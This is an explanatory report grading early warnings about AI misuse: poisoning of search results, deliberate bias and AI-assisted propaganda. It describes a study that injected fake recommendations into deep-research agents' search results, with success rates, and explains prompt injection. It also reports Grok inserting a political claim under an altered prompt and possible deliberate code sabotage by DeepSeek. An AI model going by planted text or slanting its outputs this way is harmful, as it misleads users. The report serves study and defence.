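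Researchers found that the searches often lead to the same few pages. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription, through three open research systems. Between 17 and 23 percent of the pages the systems fetched came from sites where the public can post, mostly Reddit. In one system, the same YouTube video came up for all 11 questions that compared products.

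The researchers posted nothing online. Their software intercepted the search results on the way to the agent and added a sentence recommending something that did not exist, such as a made-up Mexican restaurant in Austin. The chance that the final report named the fake is

P(report names it) = P(agent fetches the altered page) × P(report names it, if fetched)

and the results for one altered page per topic were:

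| System | Agent fetched the page | Report named the fake, if fetched | Report named the fake, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6 percent | 50.6 percent | 30.7 percent |
| STORM | 76.2 percent | 48.6 percent | 37.1 percent |
| OmniThink | 57.4 percent | 37.8 percent | 21.7 percent |

Results also varied by subject. Once the systems had fetched the altered page, they recommended an invented roadside-assistance company in 45 to 100 percent of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30 percent.

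Attaching the planted sentence to the search snippet favors the attacker, because a real commenter can't choose which 25 words of a thread a search engine shows. The researchers therefore also tested whole Reddit threads, where the planted text made up at most about 4 percent of what the agent read. The reports still named the fake in 30 to 53 percent of the cases in which the agent had fetched the thread. But no moderator had a chance to delete the comment, and the systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model that may be easier to mislead than its successors.

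It is unclear how far this applies to commercial products. Zhang and colleagues could not test an attack on those without actually publishing false material, which they considered unethical, so they could only examine the products' citations. In Google's Gemini Deep Research, 12.1 percent of citations led to sites where the public can post. In OpenAI's version, the figure was 0.4 percent, or three citations in 176 reports, so at least one company seems to have found a way to rely much less on such sites.

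Zhang and colleagues argue that ignoring these sites would make the reports worse. They measured only a small loss, from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale, but they doubt the scale captures what people's first-hand experience adds. Screening for suspicious text did not work because the planted sentences read more smoothly than genuine comments, so a filter that looks for strange writing would remove the genuine ones.

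After a draft of the study became public, moderators of medical supplement forums said people were already doing this to their forums, and the moderators changed their rules. The researchers then tried 460 questions like those people ask in such forums, and 46 of the resulting reports (10 percent) recommended a supplement that does not exist.

### What happened to the people who asked

There is good evidence that people plant false material online for chatbots to find, and that chatbots sometimes repeat it. There is hardly any evidence on whether this changes what users believe or do.

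Espreso, a Ukrainian broadcaster, reported an estimate that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked websites, including RT and Sputnik, in the last three months of 2025. That is a small share of the sites' traffic, since RT alone had more than 123 million page views. The estimate leaves out people who read a chatbot's answer without clicking on anything, probably the majority, and includes people who had asked for RT.

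The Hanover Institute was less successful. When journalists tested ChatGPT with web search, it returned several of the institute's reports with a warning that the site's origin and funding were in dispute. Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini cited Clock Tower X's sites in tests. The sites' pages also appeared 912 times in the public web archive Common Crawl in the first half of 2026, so some may end up in training data. Nobody has shown that any of this changed a reader's opinion of Israel.

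Alyukov and colleagues warn that overstating the danger is also harmful. Russian propagandists exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and alarm about disinformation can make people distrust reliable news as well. Dougan's boast to the officials in Moscow may be this kind of exaggeration.

### When the page gives the orders

In the cases so far, the chatbot worked as intended but its source was bad. Prompt injection is a different danger, in which a system follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read. A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's question and the fetched pages all as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to obey. A chatbot may therefore follow an instruction written into a web page.

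Unlike data poisoning, seeding and prompt injection leave the model unchanged. Seeding gives it a false fact, while prompt injection gives it a different task. A planted restaurant tip in a chatbot's answer may lead a user to a bad restaurant. If the chatbot can also send emails or spend money, a planted instruction could make it act against its user.

Neither the four main documents from 2017 and 2018 nor the paper on data voids describes this. The closest idea was the adversarial example in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. But these writers worried mostly about classifiers, which have no instructions to override. The weakness became important only when companies built general-purpose systems that take instructions in ordinary language.

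Tay's habit of repeating sentences on command had been a hint of this problem, since it let strangers steer a chatbot with plain language. But the trolls talked to Tay directly instead of hiding their commands in something it would read later. The writers who discussed Tay took the episode as a lesson about bad data.

### The grade

For chatbots that search the web, the grade for boyd's 2017 warning is "came true in another form". The people feeding them false material, from Reddit pranksters to governments, are the kinds described in the talk, and their material has appeared in the answers of major products. However, boyd expected them to work through training data, and they succeeded through live search instead. In the talk, boyd made no prediction about what users would come to believe, so the lack of evidence on that point does not lower the grade.

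The first good evidence dates from early 2025, more than seven years after the talk. *Data Voids* is not graded because Golebiewski and boyd were describing what people already did to search engines. Prompt injection is not graded either, because there was no warning about it to grade.

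## Building bias into AI systems on purpose

The people who run a system can change it directly, while spammers and propagandists have to get their material past a company's filters or into its search results. Yeung's 2018 article dealt mainly with attackers who hide bias in training data, but in most known cases of deliberate bias, an owner, a customer or a government skewed the system openly or by editing its rules.

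### Yeung's predictions

The article in Scientific American contains six warnings that can come true or fail separately:

- Companies would use biased algorithms to hide discrimination in lending, hiring and other business.
- Companies would release biased data as bait, hoping that competitors would train on it and spoil their own products.
- Hate groups and political advocacy organisations would use biased systems to target or exclude people by race, gender or religion.
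- Biased data would help people draw electoral districts that entrench segregation, or restrict voting rights.
- Foreign states would use bias attacks to undermine governments and sharpen divisions.
- Attackers would train systems on data they knew to be biased, and then deny any intent.

Yeung took the first warning from a US government study of big data and privacy. Legal scholars had also discussed it, under the name "masking".

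### Masking

A lender can deliberately discriminate against a racial group without recording anyone's race by rejecting applicants from certain postcodes. Suppose 500 applicants belong to group A and 500 to group B, and that 50 members of A and 400 members of B live in a handful of postcodes. Rejecting everyone from those postcodes turns down 10 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B.

A lender that doesn't intend to discriminate could end up with the same rule against certain postcodes as one that does. A system trained on old loans might find that people in those postcodes repaid less often, perhaps because earlier lenders had charged them more. The two lenders' decisions would be identical, so an investigator would need emails, design documents or testimony to prove intent.

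Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, use "masking" to mean building bias into a system on purpose, and argue that someone can deliberately introduce any bias a system could pick up by accident. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means intentionally disadvantaging a protected group, from disparate impact, which means a neutral-looking practice has a discriminatory effect (Emory and Grossman, 2026, *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*). Masking hides the intent, so disparate treatment looks like disparate impact.

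Barocas and Selbst thought discrimination by such systems was almost always unintentional. A related paper, *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, describes data mining in deliberate cases as merely a tool for people who already want to discriminate. Yeung was therefore warning about something the legal literature considered possible but rare.

Not every deliberate skew is wrong. Emory and Grossman compare a gambler who secretly uses a loaded die with a class of students who load an identical die for a contest where the teacher allows it. They judge a skew by its purpose and by whether the other people involved know about it.

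### The immigration agency's risk tool

The best-documented case is the Risk Classification Assessment, a program that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used since 2012 to recommend whether to detain people during their deportation cases. It adds up points for danger to the public and for risk of absconding, and a grid turns the two scores into a recommendation. The program uses written rules rather than machine learning, so it has no training data to poison, and ICE changes the results by editing the rules.

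Advocates for immigrants had hoped that ICE's risk assessment tool would keep low-risk people out of detention. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) obtained the tool's rules and traced how they changed. In January 2014 ICE raised the severity rating of drug possession and lowered the scores needed to count as a moderate risk, so two traffic offences in five years were enough. Headquarters told field offices that this would bring the tool's recommendations closer to the decisions officers already made. Evans and Koulish found no evidence that people previously rated low-risk had gone on to commit crimes.

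In February 2015, under President Obama, ICE stopped the tool from recommending bond for anyone. It also began scoring people who had entered the country after January 1, 2014 as high flight risks, because recent arrivals were an enforcement priority. On June 5, 2017, under President Trump, ICE stopped the tool from recommending release. It also cut referrals to a supervisor by two-thirds, and the tool began to recommend detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

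Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect of the 2017 change by comparing people whom ICE arrested just before and just after June 5. The two groups should have been much alike, so a sudden jump in detention at that date probably came from the software. The share of people released, with or without bond, fell from about 10 percent to about 5 percent. Hausman could not separate the effect of the missing recommendation from the effect of changes ICE made to the flight-risk scores at the same time.

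#### The New York lawsuit

The drop was steeper in New York. The New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid group, sued in 2020, alleging that ICE's New York office had secretly adopted a policy of releasing almost nobody. Newsday gives the figures that the judge later cited.

| Period | Released | Given bond |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to June 2017 | about 16 percent | about 13 percent |
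| June 2017 to September 2019 | under 2 percent | 0.1 percent |
| March 2022 to February 2025 | 0.8 percent | 0.4 percent |

ICE denied having such a policy. William Joyce, a deputy director of the New York office, told the court that officers considered every case individually. He said that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with a conviction or pending charges, and that more released people were failing to turn up for hearings.

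That can't explain what happened to people the tool rated low-risk, since their scores already reflected any criminal history. According to figures Hausman prepared for the plaintiffs, ICE detained 53 percent of this group without bond before the change and 96 percent afterwards. In *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020), Judge Hellerstein found a "clear and substantial likelihood" that the plaintiffs could prove the policy existed.

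The software change alone probably does not explain the New York figures, because it only halved releases nationally. The local office seems to have gone further than the tool required.

The parties settled in 2022, with ICE still disputing the allegations, according to NYCLU's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022). In 2025 Judge Hellerstein ruled that the office was breaking the settlement. He ordered ICE to draw up a compliance plan and extended outside monitoring by a day for every day ICE failed to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

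#### Was it deliberate?

ICE removed the release recommendation on purpose. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said the change was meant to match Trump's executive order calling for an end to "catch and release", according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. ICE's spokesman added that officers always made the final decision.

Amy Belsher, an NYCLU lawyer, told The Intercept (2020) that the tool's main function seemed to be to lend "a veneer of objectivity and fairness" to the process. Hausman's data give this some support. ICE pointed to human review as a check on the tool. When the tool could still recommend release, officers overrode that recommendation well over half the time, but they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain.

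The evidence does not show an intent to discriminate by race or nationality. Hausman had no demographic information and could not test for it.

ICE did not announce the change. Reuters reported it a year later, in June 2018, and the agency's spokesman confirmed it. The NYCLU cited that report in a records request the next month, which is attached to *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2018). Evans and Koulish had been asking for the scoring rules since 2014. The department first replied that it had no such records, and they had to sue to get them.

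Yeung's article came out four months after the Reuters report and did not mention the tool. By then the change was more than a year old, and ICE kept it in place. In a December 2020 court filing, the NYCLU complained that the agency was still using the 2017 version (NYCLU, 2020).

### Job applications and targeted advertisements

The clearest hiring case is much simpler than anything Yeung described. In 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against job discrimination, sued iTutorGroup, a company that hired online tutors. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that this excluded more than 200 qualified Americans. One applicant noticed after applying twice with details that were identical except for the date of birth, and getting an interview only with the later date.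 The company paid $365,000 to settle in 2023 and denied wrongdoing.

If the commission was right, the intent was plain from the rule itself, because the company had not used a proxy such as a postcode or hidden the skew in training data. But rejected applicants couldn't see the rule, and the case came to light only because one of them in effect ran an experiment.

Advertising on Facebook came closer to masking. In October 2016 reporters at the investigative news organisation ProPublica bought a housing advertisement that excluded people with an "affinity" for Black, Asian or Hispanic Americans. Facebook inferred this affinity from the pages and posts users liked, without asking their race, and approved the advertisement within minutes. The reporters bought it as a test, so it proved only that an advertiser could discriminate this way.

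In 2019, the EEOC found reasonable cause to believe that several employers had broken the law by hiding job advertisements on Facebook from women or older people. Facebook agreed that year to stop letting advertisers target housing, job and credit offers by age, gender or postcode.

Intent is harder to establish when the advertiser excludes nobody. Also in 2019, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job advertisements on Facebook and aimed them all at the same broad audience. Facebook's delivery system still showed jobs in the lumber industry mostly to white men and supermarket cashier jobs mostly to women, because it chose who saw each advertisement by predicting who would respond. An employer who knew this could rely on Facebook to skew the audience, and their records would look the same as those of an employer who didn't know.

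### Cameras that pick out an ethnic group

In April 2019 the New York Times reported that Chinese police were using face recognition to look for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority from the Xinjiang region. In one month, police in the city of Sanmenxia screened residents about 500,000 times to see whether they were Uyghurs. Later that year IPVM, a research firm that covers the surveillance industry, found the camera maker Hikvision advertising a camera that could identify Uyghurs automatically. Hikvision removed the page after IPVM asked about it.

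In December 2020 IPVM and the Washington Post reported that the telecoms company Huawei had tested in 2018 whether face-recognition software from Megvii, another Chinese company, could send the police a "Uighur alarm". Huawei said this was only a test and that nobody had used the system in practice. IPVM also found ethnicity detection in software from Alibaba's cloud division. Alibaba said it was dismayed and that the feature had never gone beyond testing.

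The developers presumably trained these classifiers on photographs labelled by ethnicity, so the skew came partly from the data, though nobody had corrupted it. The systems were meant to treat one group differently, and the product descriptions listed this as a feature. The companies disputed how much customers had used it, but they could hardly claim to have built a detector for one ethnic group by accident.

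### Grok's altered instructions

In May 2025 an xAI employee apparently gave the company's chatbot, Grok, a political slant by editing its system prompt, without changing its training data. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company writes and the model receives before each user's message. Anyone who can edit it can change every answer within minutes.

For a few hours on May 14, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other subjects. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that when a user asked Grok to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, it discussed attacks on white farmers and an anti-apartheid song. The company ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), it then said that someone had made "an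 unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m., directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as saying the unauthorized change to Grok had circumvented its code review. The company promised to publish its system prompts and stop employees from editing them without review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

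The change was clearly deliberate, but it is unclear who wanted it. xAI did not name the employee. Elon Musk, who owns the company and grew up in South Africa, had publicly made similar claims about white farmers, so some people doubted that the employee had acted alone. No evidence has emerged that Musk ordered the change. Some users asked Grok what had happened and published its explanation, but chatbots' accounts of their own instructions are unreliable.

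It was the second such incident in three months. As The Decoder (2025) notes, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February. That time, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation.

A July incident was different because xAI had written the instructions itself. It told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and within days Grok was posting antisemitic messages and praising Hitler. xAI apologised and said a faulty update had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. The company had intended to change Grok's tone but said it had not intended this result.

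### What governments require of chatbots

The Chinese government openly regulates the politics of chatbots. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A technical standard from February 2024 describes how to test models for compliance. Each company needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. To discourage blanket refusals, the standard also requires a set of questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those.

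These rules give companies a reason to skew their models by filtering the training data, fine-tuning, or blocking answers as users receive them. DeepSeek's R1 model avoided subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre even when people ran it on their own computers, where the company's live filters did not apply, so some of the skew must have been in the model's parameters.

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. The center is not neutral, because the US government competes with China on AI, but a difference in this direction is to be expected given the Chinese rules.

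The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19 percent of the time in response to ordinary requests. When the request mentioned that the user worked on industrial systems in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27 percent. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably an accidental side effect of the model's political training. Deliberate sabotage of Tibetan users could produce much the same pattern, so we can't tell from the output alone which explanation is right.

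#### The American order

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and it calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideology that distorts such models. A supplier may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

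One of the order's examples was a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures. In February 2024 Google's Gemini drew the American founding fathers and Nazi-era German soldiers as people of colour. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for cases where that made no sense. The company had therefore introduced a skew on purpose without intending that result.

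Supporters see the order as a remedy for such deliberate bias. Critics say it lets the government decide which views count as neutral and gives companies a financial reason to agree. The text can support both readings, since it bans hidden ideological bias in general but singles out one ideology. There is no well-known evidence that the order has changed any model's answers. It applies only to what the government buys, whereas the Chinese rules cover services for the public.

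### Why the known cases come from insiders

In all these cases, the people responsible had legitimate access to the system because they owned it, worked for its owner, paid to use it or regulated it. Nobody has documented a case in which an outsider inserted bias into the training data of a system that decides about loans, jobs or detention.

Convenience explains much of this. ICE only had to delete a menu option, and the person at xAI only had to edit some text. An outsider would face the same obstacles as people who try to poison language models, and would also have to get into a private data set instead of posting on the public web.

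But outsiders might also be harder to catch. The seven main cases in this section all involve insiders: the ICE tool, iTutorGroup, job advertising on Facebook, Uyghur detection, Grok, Chinese chatbots and Gemini. Suppose outsiders skewed systems exactly as often as insiders, and each case had the same small chance of coming to light. The probability of seeing seven insider cases and no outsider ones would then be below 1 percent. If outsiders were only a tenth as likely to be caught, the expected number of known outsider cases would be 0.7, and the chance of seeing none would be about even.

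A tenth is not an absurd figure. Investigators found several of the insider cases through records that only an institution produces, such as ICE's scoring rules or a Hikvision product page. A poisoned loan data set would look like the biased data lenders already have, as Yeung argued when discussing deniability.

Insiders can also escape notice, though. People noticed Grok's altered prompt because the chatbot brought up South Africa in answers about baseball. If the same instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, users might have taken the answers for an opinion the model had learned. Learned systems are also harder to check than written rules. ICE uses a machine-learning program called the Hurricane Score to predict whether people it monitors outside detention will abscond. Abhilasha Khanal complains in a journal of the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA, 2026)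 that ICE does not disclose the program's inputs or how the program weighs them. If someone had skewed it, the change would not show up as a missing menu option.

The lack of outsider cases is therefore weak evidence on its own. Outsiders also need more effort, so insiders are the more likely source of most deliberate bias, but this doesn't rule out that outsiders sometimes succeed.

### The grades

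Yeung's warning about hiding discrimination in lending and hiring is graded "came true in another form". Employers used software to exclude people, but the documented cases relied on explicit age and gender settings, not disguised factors or biased data. There is no comparable documented case in lending, where the incentive to disguise a rule is at least as strong.

The warning that companies would release biased data as bait has not come true. The closest example is artists who alter their pictures to confuse image generators, but they do not sell a competing product.

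The prediction that biased systems would be used to target or exclude people is graded "came true in another form". Yeung expected hate groups and advocacy organisations to use them, but the documented cases involve Chinese police and, if immigration status counts among Yeung's "other characteristics", ICE. Both uses began before October 2018, so the article deserves less credit for foresight than the grade suggests.

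The redistricting warning has not come true, at least as Yeung described it. Mapmakers have long used software to draw unfair districts, but they need accurate data about where voters live, because biased data would make their maps less reliable.

Foreign states have published slanted material for chatbots to repeat, as the Pravda network appears to do, but nobody has shown that this undermined a government or deepened a division. The warning is graded "attempted without the predicted effect". That grade is generous, because publishing a false news article is quite different from a bias attack on a system that makes decisions.

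The last warning, about reusing data known to be biased and denying intent, cannot be judged true or false, because anyone who did this well would leave the same evidence as someone who had been careless.

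## Automated propaganda and false personas

Propagandists can benefit from an AI system without tampering with it. Used as its maker intended, it can write posts, translate them and invent people to publish them. Between 2017 and 2019, several writers warned that this would happen on a scale that people working by hand could not match.

### The predictions

Chessen made the boldest predictions. In 2017, some simple bots repeated a message at high volume, and others faked popularity by liking and following. A third kind, which Chessen called roadblock bots, buried activists' hashtags in gibberish or threatened people until they went quiet. He expected AI to soon write the messages instead of people, and chatbots to become indistinguishable from people in a broad range of conversations within several years. Because each additional copy would cost almost nothing, millions could run around the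 clock. Many would end up trying to persuade one another, and their output would drown out human conversation. He also predicted that within ten years people would be unable to tell whether they were dealing with a human online.

The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI described specific propaganda schemes. In one, AI analyses social networks to find influential people, whom propagandists then approach with offers or target with disinformation. In another, bots flood a channel with false or distracting material to make real information harder to find. The report added that propagandists might gain even if they persuaded nobody, because some political groups benefit when people trust nothing they read.

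### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages. It could write a coherent page on a familiar subject such as Brexit in about half its attempts, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, spam and phishing as possible abuses of such models. The company therefore published only a small version and withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model.

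The argument was that people would make more fakes if fakes became cheaper to make. OpenAI did not expect to stop this, because other researchers could build a similar model. To gain time, it released larger versions of its model in stages, in May, August and November 2019, and looked for misuse between releases.

OpenAI monitored forums where people discuss fraud and disinformation and found very little misuse of GPT-2. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by August OpenAI considered unskilled attackers a less immediate threat than it had thought. They still needed a person to check the output. Skilled groups, such as those working for governments, could have been using the model undetected.

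When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the full model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the next largest. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write white supremacist or jihadist propaganda, but did not report that any had.

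OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but considered that rate too low to rely on alone. Suppose 1 percent of posts on a platform are machine-written and the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of human posts. Out of 10,000 posts, it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts would have been written by people.

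The closest case to the feared flood of machine-written text was a test by a student. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and submitted them to a US government website. They made up more than half of the comments on the proposal. Weiss then told the officials and withdrew his comments. His experiment showed that one person could swamp a small public consultation.

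In 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported no successful malicious deployments since GPT-2's release. Professional threat analysts told OpenAI that they had seen no change in the operations of state-backed groups. The analysts thought that nobody had shown that language models wrote much better than existing methods, and that controlling the models' output was still difficult.

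### The steps of an influence operation

Writing is only part of a propagandist's work. The table lists the main steps and, for each, the approximate date by which AI was doing some of it in a documented operation.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Staff read profiles and forums | AI researches people's public posts (by 2024) |
| Write | Staff write, or copy from other sites | AI drafts and rewrites articles (2023) |
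| Translate | Staff, or stilted translation software | AI writes more natural text in many languages (by 2024) |
| Create personas | Stolen photographs, invented biographies | AI makes faces (2019), then names and biographies (by 2024) |
| Post | Staff or simple bots | AI decides which account acts, and when (2025) |
| Reply | Staff | AI answers other people's posts (by 2024) |
| Measure | Staff follow likes and shares | AI summarises what channels are doing (by 2024) |

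How much this saves depends on how much of the work AI takes over. If AI does a share s of the work for free, the same staff can produce at most

1 / (1 − s)

times as much as before. Suppose that writing and translating take up 60 percent of the staff's time. AI could then raise output to 2.5 times its old level, but no further, because people would still have to open accounts, get past the platforms' checks and find an audience. Chessen's near-zero cost requires AI to do almost everything.

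AI was not yet running influence campaigns largely on its own in the spring of 2026. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model was more capable than earlier ones but still needed substantial human direction for most steps. It was poor at managing personas and networks of accounts. The version with full safety training refused the task. Stronger models have come out since.

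### Fake faces, human writers

Creating fake personas was the first step in propaganda to change. Fake accounts used to rely on stolen photographs, which anyone could trace with an image search. By 2019, free software could produce a convincing portrait of a person who did not exist. That December, Facebook removed a pro-Trump network in which many accounts used such portraits.

In 2020 people linked to the Internet Research Agency set up Peace Data, a fake left-wing news site. Its invented editors had AI-generated photographs, but these were a small part of the operation. Real freelance journalists wrote many of the articles without knowing who was paying them.

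### The first company disclosures

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, let anyone with a browser generate fluent text in dozens of languages. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five campaigns whose accounts the company had closed in the previous three months. Two were Russian, one was Chinese, one was Iranian, and a commercial firm in Israel ran the fifth.

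All five groups used AI for routine tasks. A Russian group that OpenAI named Bad Grammar used ChatGPT to debug a Telegram bot and write short political comments. Another Russian operation, Doppelganger, used it to translate articles and write comments in five languages. The Chinese network Spamouflage used it to research social media activity. Some of the groups generated replies to their own posts to make them look popular. All of them mixed AI output with manually written posts or copied memes, and some accidentally published the model's refusals.

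OpenAI rated the five operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. An operation scores higher if it spreads to more platforms, reaches genuine communities or the mainstream media, and finally provokes a political response or a call to violence. None of the five scored above 2, meaning they posted on several platforms but did not spread to real communities. Ben Nimmo, who devised the scale and by then worked for OpenAI, said in a story carried by the American public radio station WFDD that new technology had not solved the operators' old problem of getting people to believe them.

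The failure was not limited to AI. In December 2021 the researchers Josh Goldstein and Renée DiResta published "China's Fake Twitter Accounts Are Tweeting Into the Void" in Foreign Policy. By 2024 the fake accounts made fewer language mistakes but still had hardly any genuine followers.

### DCWeekly before and after AI

The Russian-linked website DCWeekly offers the best evidence of what AI does for a working propaganda outlet, because its operators switched to AI mid-campaign. The site posed as a Washington news outlet and listed invented journalists. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected the 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023.

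Until September 20 of that year the operators copied articles from a few sources, mostly the far-right site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, and replaced the source's name with their own. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere the same day, many of them by Fox News. The operators had instructed an OpenAI model to rewrite the articles with a slant. They revealed this by publishing some of the model's notes, including a note that the article favoured Republicans and Trump.

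Output rose to 2.4 times its earlier daily level. Wack and colleagues compared it with a busy period before the switch. Using the two slack months just before the switch would have made the increase look larger. The researchers could not rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time.

Easier writing probably doesn't explain the increase, since rewriting an article takes more work than copying it. AI probably helped more with other steps. The leaked notes show that it scored articles for importance, apparently to choose which ones to use, and it could translate Russian state media. It also let the operators use mainstream articles that lacked the slant they wanted.

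Wack and colleagues also concluded that the site covered a wider range of subjects. They estimated how each article divided among 28 topics and calculated its entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)

Here p₁ is the share of the article devoted to the first topic, and so on. An article about one topic scores 0, and an article that mixes several scores higher. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, so individual articles became more mixed on average. This doesn't show that the site as a whole covered more topics, because 28 articles on 28 different topics would all score 0 if each kept to its subject. The change in sources is better evidence of breadth, as are the separate topic scores, which showed more coverage of guns, crime and international news. The increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

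Finally, a survey of 880 American adults tested ten articles about Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. AI therefore increased the number of articles without a measurable loss of persuasiveness. The survey can't show how many people read these articles on the real site, or how many of those believed them.

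DCWeekly's most successful story falsely claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media accounts repeated it, as did members of the US Congress, and the BBC reported that it influenced the debate on aid to Ukraine. Congress nevertheless approved a large aid package in April 2024. Wack and colleagues describe such stories as carefully crafted. They treat the site's mass of rewritten news, which AI greatly increased, mainly as a backdrop that made the site look genuine.

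### Influence for hire

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a more automated operation, in which a commercial service used Claude to run more than a hundred social media accounts that promoted its clients' political views. Claude also decided when each account should comment on, like or share a real person's post, whereas simple bots had followed fixed rules. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. None of their posts went viral, but the service apparently aimed for long-term contact instead.

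GoLaxy, a Beijing company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, seems to have had larger ambitions. In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University revealed the existence of internal company documents. According to a New York Times report archived in the AI Incident Database, GoLaxy privately claimed that it could influence public opinion for the Chinese government with a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that the company had profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thinkers. Its synthetic personas could adapt to particular audiences. It allegedly used them before Taiwan's 2024 election and against critics of Hong Kong's 2020 security law.

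Even if the documents are genuine, they may exaggerate, because they include the claims of a company that sells influence. Nobody has shown that its personas changed anyone's mind. Axios could not independently verify the documents, but Brett Goldstein has since made the archive public in *The GoLaxy Documents*. GoLaxy denied the allegations. However, The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that sections of the company's website, including one on its government relationships, began to disappear after the New York Times asked GoLaxy for comment. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) lists GoLaxy among several for-profit firms that help the Chinese Communist Party influence opinion abroad.

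### A think tank with borrowed experts

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the most elaborate Russian operation the company had found since the invasion of Ukraine. As part of the operation, the International Burke Institute claimed to be an Israel-based community of experts. It ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia, and its website listed scholars such as Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama.

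The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site, and told it to remove any sign that they were Russian. They also had it write replies to real people on Substack, usually asking them to follow the institute. The website needed little AI because most of its articles appear to have been copied. OpenAI checked 36 that were attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 had been published elsewhere. One, on migration policy, appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the institute also listed at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of it.

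The posts typically drew few views. The operation's Telegram channels did better, with roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the whole campaign at the lower end of Category 3 on the Breakout Scale. The campaign's use of AI also helped expose it, because the investigation began with the posts that ChatGPT had written.

### The 2026 midterms

In October 2026, people familiar with US intelligence told Bloomberg that Russia, China and Iran were active online around the November 3 midterm elections, with Russia the most aggressive. Drozdiak (2026) reported in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that foreign operators had used ChatGPT and Claude to plan large campaigns abroad, but that it was unclear whether they were using those methods against the midterms.

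Some operations had already joined American political arguments. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described a network, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write posts against building data centres in the United States. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* (2026), the network achieved almost nothing.

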